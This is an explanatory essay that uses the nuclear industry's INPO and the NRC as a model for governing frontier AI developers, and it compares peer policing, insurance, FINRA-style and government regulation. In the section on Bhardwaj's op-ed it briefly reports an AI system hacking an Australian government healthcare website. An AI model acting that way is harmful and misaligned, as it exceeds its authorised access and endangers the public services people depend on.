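# The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a Precedent for Governing AI

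## How INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversee US reactors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, non-profit organization that American electric utilities founded in 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants and share lessons from their failures. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors and can order them to shut down. INPO has no such legal power. Its members pay for it, sit on its board and lend it their engineers, yet it grades each of their plants from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with the heads of all the other utilities. Some researchers and commentators want the companies that train the most capable AI models to create a similar organization. Others prefer a body with legal powers or doubt that the comparison holds. Judging between these views requires knowing what INPO does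 and how much of its work is backed by the NRC's authority.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but no clear warning had reached the crew in Pennsylvania. The accident thus involved a failure to share experience within the industry, as well as faulty equipment and poor training. Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive in 2010, cited weaknesses in operating standards, training, the sharing of experience and emergency response in testimony to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear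 the example for safety culture* (2010).

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The commission wanted strict standards from the regulator, but it addressed its first recommendation to the utilities: "the industry must also set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities created INPO two months later, in December 1979. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), retold this history because that commission was considering a similar institute for oil drillers. It drew on Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees found that officials remembered the utilities before the accident as a set of baronies, each operating on its own. They changed because every utility could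 see after the accident that the worst-run plant in the country might put them all out of business, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other.

INPO now has 22 members, comprising every organization licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, according to a chapter INPO wrote about itself for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its board consists of members' chief executives and its own, and it has an advisory council of outsiders. Members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have, which cover most of a budget of about $110 million. INPO has about 305 permanent staff, and employees on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months bring the total to roughly 375. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, gives slightly lower numbers of 300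 permanent staff and about 60 on loan. INPO matches industry salaries, and the oil spill commission thought this had spared it the gap in expertise often found in government inspectorates.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A team visits each plant about every two years. Since 2021 the visits have alternated between a full peer review and a lighter "continuum site visit". The full reviews are carried out under the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the international body that operators founded after the Chernobyl accident. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. A continuum site visit has a core team of four people, which INPO enlarges if the plant has been performing poorly.

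A full review takes 18 to 25 people. When the oil spill commission described the process, a third of a typical team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and the rest were peers who had joined for that one visit. Peers may not inspect their own employer. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people in 2025 for reviews and similar short assignments. These exchanges are useful in themselves, because a maintenance manager who has spent two weeks examining another plant goes home with ideas and probably some sense of how his own plant would look to a reviewer.

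An INPO inspection lasts five or six weeks. The team spends the first two studying data that the plant has sent in, and the next two on site. It judges the plant against performance objectives and criteria that INPO writes with the industry, which are often stricter than federal rules. These cover 15 areas, including operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry and fire protection, as well as matters that belong to no single department, such as how well the plant learns from its own mistakes. The inspectors watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies and, when the schedule allows, observe a refuelling outage, a startup or a planned fire drill. They also assess the plant's safety culture, which is roughly whether people there put nuclear safety first when something else is pressing. INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists.

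INPO spends another week on internal review and writing, and perhaps one more going through the results with its president. The utility's chief executive hears the findings in person at an exit meeting, where INPO staff also share hunches about problems that have not yet shown up in the plant's performance. For each serious gap they have found, they write an "area for improvement" that documents the gap and its causes. The utility must respond to each one in writing with the action it plans, and INPO checks at the next evaluation whether the utility took that action.

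INPO also grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which means operational problems bad enough to trigger a shutdown. According to the oil spill commission, around 2010 about 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

At INPO's annual conference, usually in November, its president takes chief executives into a private room, without their staff, and reveals the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to receiving an Academy Award. Claims Journal reported in August 2010 that attendance at the meeting on evaluations is compulsory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told its reporter that he always knew what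 was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. Morris was not neutral, since he was recommending INPO to the oil industry. Still, much of the private meeting's purpose is to get the head of a company with dozens of power stations to keep its two reactors in mind.

### What follows a poor result

When a plant handles a maintenance task badly, INPO starts by offering help. It looks for someone at another plant who does that task particularly well and sends that person with INPO staff. Weaker plants get priority for this help. Chief executives who hear about a colleague's troubles in the closed session may also offer to lend staff.

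INPO also watches plants between visits. Each of its monitoring leaders follows about six stations, checks their data for early signs of decline, and sends station managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO sorts the stations by performance and by how likely they are to sustain it. Stations in the lightest category, Monitoring, have routine contact with INPO. Those in Augmented Monitoring get closer engagement and a detailed improvement plan. A plant in Full Monitoring generally cannot recover without outside help, and INPO may single it out for "Special Focus". Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, said just under 70 percent of stations were in the lightest category, counting the foreign ones that report to Atlanta. INPO wants to raise that share to 90 percent by 2030.

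If a utility will not cooperate, INPO escalates in steps. Its chief executive calls the utility's chief executive, then goes to the utility's board of directors if necessary, and the utility may have to appear before INPO's own board. The last step is suspension from membership. By INPO's account in the NRC national report, every licence holder has been a member without interruption, so INPO has never used that step. It can still exert considerable pressure without suspending a member. Ellis testified that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or to delay starting them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania also contributed to several executives losing their jobs in 1988, though by then the NRC had ordered the plant shut.

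### How one plant's failure becomes every plant's rule

INPO's evaluations find problems at the plant being inspected. The other half of its work, which it calls operating experience, is supposed to ensure that warnings from events like the one at Davis-Besse reach other plants. According to an NRC document from the early 1980s, this work needed a central office because US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and sifting them was too expensive for any one utility.

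INPO's response to fuel rod failures shows how plants' reports can lead to required action. Fuel rods are the thin metal tubes that hold a reactor's uranium, and loose debris in the cooling water can wear holes in them. A plant where this happens reports it in INPO's shared database, which the other members can read. The most urgent reports are due within six business days, the next class within about a month, and ordinary ones within 90 days. INPO's analysts then screen the reports and look for patterns. In 2017 and 2018, they identified sites with recent fuel failures and sent each a team of one INPO fuel specialist and two industry peers to learn what had caused the failures and what remedies the sites were trying. INPO circulated its findings in a trend report in mid-2018. In 2019, it issued a "Level 2" event report, which set a new standard for eliminating failures caused by debris.

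That last document was binding even on plants that had never had a leaking rod. INPO sorts its event reports into four levels. Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that members must follow, and evaluators check on their visits whether a station's response has been effective. Levels 3 and 4 only inform members of events and trends. The mandatory standard came about two years after the first fuel visits. INPO was still working on the problem in 2024, when it joined the fuel suppliers in visiting the factories that make the rods.

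INPO handles training separately, through its National Academy for Nuclear Training. The academy evaluates the programmes in which utilities train operators, technicians and engineers, and an independent accrediting board decides whether each one passes. The board draws on a pool of 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and other industrial training, including some NRC nominees. Five members sit on each case, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board renews accreditation every six years and may put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. According to the NRC, all operating plants had accredited programmes in 2023. The NRC accepts accreditation as one way of meeting its own training rule. Place described accreditation as the only part of INPO's work tied directly to federal regulation.

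### The insurer

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, insures nuclear plants against damage on their own sites, including decontamination, destroyed equipment and interrupted power. NEIL requires the utilities to be active members of INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to notify NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission looked into the matter, no utility had ever tried to leave, and the commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing coverage from any that did.

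NEIL also uses INPO's findings to set premiums, and sites with top grades pay less. In 2011, NEIL's staff could look at the ratings in INPO's offices at least once a year but could not take copies. INPO's members have since instructed it to make copies of the evaluation reports available to NEIL, which reads them for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. This gives INPO a stronger hold over its members than peer pressure alone would, because a chief executive may be able to put up with colleagues' disapproval for a year or two but would find it much harder to run a reactor uninsured.

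### What the NRC does, and what it may see

The government also regulates reactors directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may operate a commercial reactor without a federal licence, and the NRC sets the conditions. Its resident inspectors work at the plants full time, and specialists join them for particular inspections. When the NRC finds a violation, it can fine the utility, change, suspend or revoke the licence, or order a shutdown. In its review of 2022, the NRC (2023) put 87 of 93 reactors in its highest performance category, and even these 87 stayed under a baseline programme of thousands of inspection hours per reactor. The NRC announced these results publicly, whereas INPO keeps its grades confidential.

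The NRC inspects for compliance with federal standards in specific areas. INPO looks more broadly at how well a utility runs its plant, and it also reviews the corporate head office, where the NRC does not usually go. Because the two could easily interfere with each other's work, they agreed on terms in the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO. A newer version is dated December 1, 2022. The 2007 text is not legally binding, and the NRC reserved the right to depart from it whenever its duties required.

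Under the NRC memorandum, INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read evaluation reports at the plant. NRC managers may also read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. An NRC observer may join an evaluation if the host utility consents, and both sides expected this to happen several times a year. INPO sends the agency its finished event reports, which NRC staff can read on an internal network but may not publish. It also supplies equipment and performance data so that utilities don't have to report it twice.

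In return, the NRC intends to cut down on inspections that would duplicate INPO's. It will pursue a fault that INPO has found only if the fault is a significant safety problem and the NRC has no other reasonable way to do its job. If an INPO evaluation leads a utility to discover a breach of the rules, the NRC applies the same enforcement policy as if the utility had found the breach by itself, so as not to discourage utilities from being candid with INPO. The NRC also avoids citing INPO's training documents as a way to satisfy federal requirements, because doing so could appear to turn private guidance into law.

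INPO's duty to disclose problems comes from its own policy. When INPO finds something that a utility must report to the NRC, it tells the utility's managers and leaves the reporting to them. If the utility has not reported a breach of federal regulations, INPO has committed to making sure the NRC knows about it. Falling short of excellence does not violate those regulations, so INPO need not notify the government when a plant has a mediocre grade and a long list of areas for improvement.

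Congress worried early on that the NRC might come to rely on INPO. In 1991 its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The GAO also examined whether the NRC relied on INPO's messages to alert plants to safety problems instead of issuing its own notices. This matters to the public because the NRC publishes its notices, while INPO's reports go only to the industry and the NRC. Under the 2007 memorandum, the NRC may not skip a notice solely because INPO has covered the issue, though it may take that coverage into account.

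### Why the reports are secret

INPO's evaluators depend on plant workers to tell them frankly what is wrong. INPO argues that workers will do so only if they trust that the information will stay private and be used to improve the plant. Members may not share evaluation reports outside their own companies or use them to gain an advantage over a competitor, and INPO expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits where they can. INPO removes the site's name before sharing a lesson from an evaluation with other plants.

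Sharing documents with the NRC puts this secrecy at risk, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked for INPO's event reports, which the NRC had been receiving since 1982, as Judge Edwards recounted at an earlier stage of the case. The NRC refused, citing the act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued. Under a 1974 precedent, such information counted as confidential only if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain information in future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

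The full federal appeals court in Washington sided with the NRC in August 1992, by seven judges to four. Judge Buckley (1992), in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, kept the old test for information that companies must hand over but set an easier one for information they give voluntarily. The government may withhold voluntary information if it is of a kind the supplier would not customarily release to the public, and INPO's reports met that description. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 1993, as the Department of Justice recorded.

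The case concerned event reports. INPO's plant evaluations also have a simpler protection, because NRC staff can read them at the plant or in Atlanta without taking a copy into the agency's files, and the act covers only records that an agency holds. Under the 1992 ruling, the secrecy of anything INPO does send to the NRC depends on INPO sending it voluntarily. If Congress had required INPO to hand over the same reports, the stricter test would have applied.

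## Proposals for a safety body among AI developers

Proposals for an AI safety body differ in how much they leave to the companies' choice. Some would have developers watch or insure one another, as nuclear utilities do. Others would have Congress create a private body with legally binding rules, and still others would give the job to a government agency. Only the proposals for peer policing are modeled on the nuclear industry. The most detailed design for a body with legal powers never mentions INPO, and the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on in September 2026 is modeled on a regulator of stockbrokers.

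### Peer policing on the nuclear model

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, where human safety is paramount. They think voluntary initiatives could be important in AI too, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the expertise and money to deal with risks as they emerge. They wrote the paper because strategies for reducing AI risk increasingly rely on voluntary measures, which they think deserve more scrutiny.

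Akhil Bhardwaj makes the case more urgently in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article published by Live Science in October 2026. He writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", almost exactly what Rees said of the utilities. If one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others may take it as permission. He cites an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a water system. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential, but his more immediate question is whether the companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He offers the nuclear industry as the blueprint.

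Companies that are hostages of each other copy each other's bad behaviour in Bhardwaj's account, and in Rees's they also share the blame for it. The shared blame explains why a company might pay to have its rivals inspected. In an invented example, a serious accident at any one of five equally large developers would cost each of them $10 billion, because customers would desert all five and governments would restrict all five. One firm could save $150 million by skipping a safeguard, which would add one percentage point to the risk of an accident. Its own expected loss would be 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it would gain $50 million by skipping the safeguard. The other four would lose an expected $400 million between them and save nothing.

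All five firms have the same incentive to drop the safeguard. If they all do, each saves $150 million but faces about five extra percentage points of accident risk, which costs it an expected $500 million. Each ends up $350 million worse off than if all five had kept the safeguard. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because every firm gains from the others' care while saving the cost of its own. All five can avoid the loss by paying for inspectors and submitting to them, provided that the inspectors cost less than the losses they prevent. The result depends on the numbers. A firm that expected to lose more than $15 billion of its own money in an accident would keep the safeguard without inspectors.

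Cristian Trout proposes that an insurer do much of the monitoring. The usual objection is that an insured firm has less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's own efforts outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge riskier ones more, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse to cover those that ignore its safety code.

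Trout thinks insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI because so many other incentives there work against safety. He writes that developers are racing for market share, that safety research is expensive up front and much of its benefit goes to competitors, and that young companies backed by venture capital tend to be overconfident. He also lists the shared-reputation problem, which he calls "an AI Three Mile Island".

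He does not expect the right kind of insurance to develop on its own, so he wants a law that requires developers to carry it. The law would require cover for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up just to insure itself. The aim is a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. NEIL is roughly this for the nuclear utilities, except that it leaves most of the inspecting to INPO.

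Suppose the $50 billion in the example of the five firms were damage that a mutual insurer had to pay for. If the mutual priced the risk correctly, it would add $500 million to the premium of any firm that skipped the safeguard, far more than the $150 million the firm would save. Pricing the risk correctly is hard, however, because nobody has claims data for a catastrophe of this kind. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not pay for his research.

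### A private regulator with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the US securities industry's own private regulator. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Lawyers call this a supervised self-regulatory organization. Congress has set up others for futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a detailed design for one for AI.

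Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who once worked at the White House budget office, first proposed the idea in April 2026. In June, Google adopted the structure in its framework for federal AI policy and called the body a "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would supervise, and he told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

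A safety body appealed partly because the government's existing approach looked improvised. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. According to Thomas, the developers did not think this approach was working, and apparently neither did the government.

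Under Thomas's design, any organisation with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. In mid-2026 only a handful of models on the market had reached that threshold. The supervising agency could change the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas gives the agency this power because membership determines who pays and who votes, and established firms would be tempted to set the threshold to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

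Independent governors would outnumber the industry's on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A candidate for an independent seat would need the votes of a majority of each group, which should keep out both people the industry does not respect and people it controls. Hassabis imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, on such a board. Thomas would prefer people with judgment and political savvy, and thinks an activist investor would suit the role better than an eminent academic.

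The body would write the rules, subject to the supervisor's approval. Thomas worries that industry would write one set that satisfied the statute and then stop, so he would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use them. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing for a borderline model, while the supervisor would keep the heavy ones, including large fines and suspending a model already on the market. A developer could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, and finally a federal court.

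INPO has almost none of these powers. No statute requires utilities to join, though their insurer does, and INPO's recommendations bind them only because they are members. INPO cannot fine anyone, and its harshest penalty is suspension from membership. Thomas's scheme, by contrast, exists to give private rules legal force. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, while FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions. Under Thomas's scheme, a developer that took its case to federal court would argue it largely in public.

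They also rely on different motives. Utilities police each other because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. Thomas expects AI developers to want strict enforcement because they are rivals and each safety rule burdens some firms more than others, so some firm will always gain from seeing a particular rule enforced. That is plausible in such a competitive industry. But a firm that hopes to see its competitor punished is unlikely to tell that competitor about its own near misses, and INPO's operating-experience work depends on members sharing theirs. Thomas partly provides for this with a standing committee of safety officers from all the developers, modeled on one at the grid-reliability body, who could take emerging risks straight to the board.

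Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, faster procedures and freedom to pay market salaries. He doubts that it would, because good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year and Congress does not write statutes that let civil servants earn that much. He also argues that agency independence has lost its value now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, whereas the president could not remove the members of a private board. His full design would still need legislation. As a stopgap, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows some cooperation between competitors, to sponsor a voluntary version exempt from antitrust liability.

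### Direct regulation by government

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that the government regulate frontier AI much as it regulates aviation, an approach closer to the NRC's than to INPO's. A federal agency, rather than the manufacturer's competitors, must certify a new airliner's design before the manufacturer can sell it for passenger service, and the agency can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe.

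The example of the five firms illustrates the case for direct regulation. Suppose another safeguard would cost a firm $600 million and also cut the risk of an accident by one percentage point. The industry's expected loss from skipping it is $500 million, so even a perfectly run peer body would let the firm skip it if the body considered only its members' money. But suppose the accident would also do $200 billion of damage to people outside the industry, which the companies would never have to pay for. The expected loss to those people from skipping the safeguard is $2 billion. Peer policing can stop one company from risking the others' reputations, but it gives companies no reason to count harm to anyone else. Trout's insurance would help if the law made developers liable for that harm. Otherwise, someone who is not a member of the peer body needs to represent the public in decisions about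 safeguards.

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, made a similar complaint about the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. He told the Associated Press that the companies' unsafe decisions harm the American people, and that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" would reduce the harm. The same report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), also quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after recent disclosures of AI hacking incidents. Bill Gates had said a week earlier that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

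The history of the accord supports these critics' concern about who writes the rules. But their preferred remedy, a government agency, leaves open Thomas's question about where the agency would find its engineers. People in the industry do not always keep to one position. Amodei wanted aviation-style regulation in June, called on companies to coordinate their own testing and auditing in September, and signed the accord two weeks later. He said that day, "The mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion."

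### What the companies have set up

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit association for sharing safety practices and information. In late 2026 it was working on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. It published a framework on them as part of its work on cyber risks, invited outside comments until December 21, and promised to update the framework as people discover new jailbreaks. This resembles INPO's work circulating lessons, but the Forum does not send teams into its members' offices to grade them, as INPO does at nuclear plants.

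Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a stronger arrangement. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target date of the end of 2026 or early 2027.

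Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first hoped for a body with federal oversight. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary by 李 of The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, which left SAFA without a federal supervisor.

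SAFA would decide how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who is qualified to audit them. It would also specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. The working group had not settled who could join, whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models. The group expected the first evaluations to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the new body would shut competitors out of writing the standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes respond to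 public concern by founding another organisation.

No launch of SAFA appears to have been announced by early December 2026, and it had no confirmed members or board. The people discussed for its leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, was a possible scientific adviser. 李 reports that the working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. SAFA's founders modelled it on FINRA, but the reported plan did not set out any enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA's rules bind brokers because Congress requires membership and the SEC backs the rules. Without either, SAFA would have to rely on persuasion, as INPO does, but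 without INPO's insurer.

On September 29, five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and published a separate agreement, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which some reports call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed it. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign. Zuckerberg was the chief author, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and he circulated a draft before the executives met. He told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

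Each signatory promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but the accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

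Trump also gave reporters a short version of the shared-reputation argument: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, and "they're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The commitments do not provide for such policing. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Google's engineers would not inspect OpenAI under the commitments, and Anthropic's chief executive would not be told how Meta scored. The four firms in the example that stood to lose $400 million would therefore still not know that the fifth had dropped its safeguard.

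The accord originally had no timetable, but in early December the signatories agreed on one with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

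## Whether INPO made nuclear plants safer, and how far it relied on the regulator

American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. In 1980 they produced on average about 56 percent of the electricity they could have made at full power. The figure was 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that by 2010 the industry also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and had cut what the commission called "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. No American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979.

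It is harder to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO. The oil spill commission credited it only "in part". In the same decades, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and companies that ran many reactors bought plants from companies that ran one or two. Most of the rise in output also came in the 1990s, after INPO's first ten years. Even Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power and thinks INPO is far better than the NRC, attributes much of the 1980s gain to demand. Utilities had built more capacity than they needed, and they ran their reactors harder once demand caught up.

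*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, an MIT master's thesis by Khan (1998), used a computer simulation to study INPO's effect. Khan modelled how information moves through the industry and how INPO deals with its members, then linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Such a simulation is a set of equations. One might relate the number of other plants' failures that a maintenance crew studies to the number of faults it catches, and another might relate those faults to breakdowns some months later. The modeller can then remove INPO from the simulation and see what changes, which nobody can do in the real industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT research from 1998, evidently Khan's, found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output.

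The simulation makes it plausible that shared lessons improve plants and describes how they could, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. If the modeller assumes that crews who read INPO's reports catch more faults, the simulated plant will break down less often, by an amount that depends on the numbers the modeller chose.

### Peach Bottom

The history of a single plant can show more about who caused what. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent a twelve-page letter to a board committee of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom. The letter listed 31 events since 1984. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC, so INPO's dealings with a bad plant, which are normally confidential, are public in this case (Austin 1988).

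After its December 1984 evaluation, INPO told the company's two top executives that performance was declining. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and the plant's managers suspected that head office would overrule them if they tried. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, its worst grade. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about it. In March 1986 there was an error with the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants. After another early evaluation that October, INPO raised the grade to a 4.

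The NRC had no more success. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 over a series of errors by licensed operators, and its senior staff official wrote to the chief executive, according to the NRC's later account. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately in November. The company responded with new improvement plans and a reorganisation. It also hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers and once refused to let one into the controls area. The engineers complained to the company's managers without success, and then told the NRC what they had seen.

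On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors because operators had been sleeping on shift. The agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run them safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Witnesses in the company's own investigation also described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

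The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted this order, but Pate's letter credits the engineers. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom stayed in service for more than a year after receiving one. The insurer, NEIL, does not seem to have stepped in either. The company had told INPO in 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation report on its reactors, but none of the 31 events Pate lists is an action by NEIL.

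INPO had more effect after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it assembled a five-person industry panel to advise on recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. In August, Pate told the board committee that the NRC might well approve a restart under the plan, but that the improvements would probably not last because head office had not changed. The company's chief operating officer disagreed, citing a consulting firm that had supposedly found the problems to be unique to the plant. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated in head office and that he had told the company so weeks earlier. In September, INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when he had just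 reorganised.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also noted that the company had removed operators and plant managers but had apparently held nobody at head office to account. Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On March 7 the company announced that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire in April, and that it was hiring Corbin McNeill, an executive on loan from another utility, to run its nuclear operations. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) recorded both changes. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

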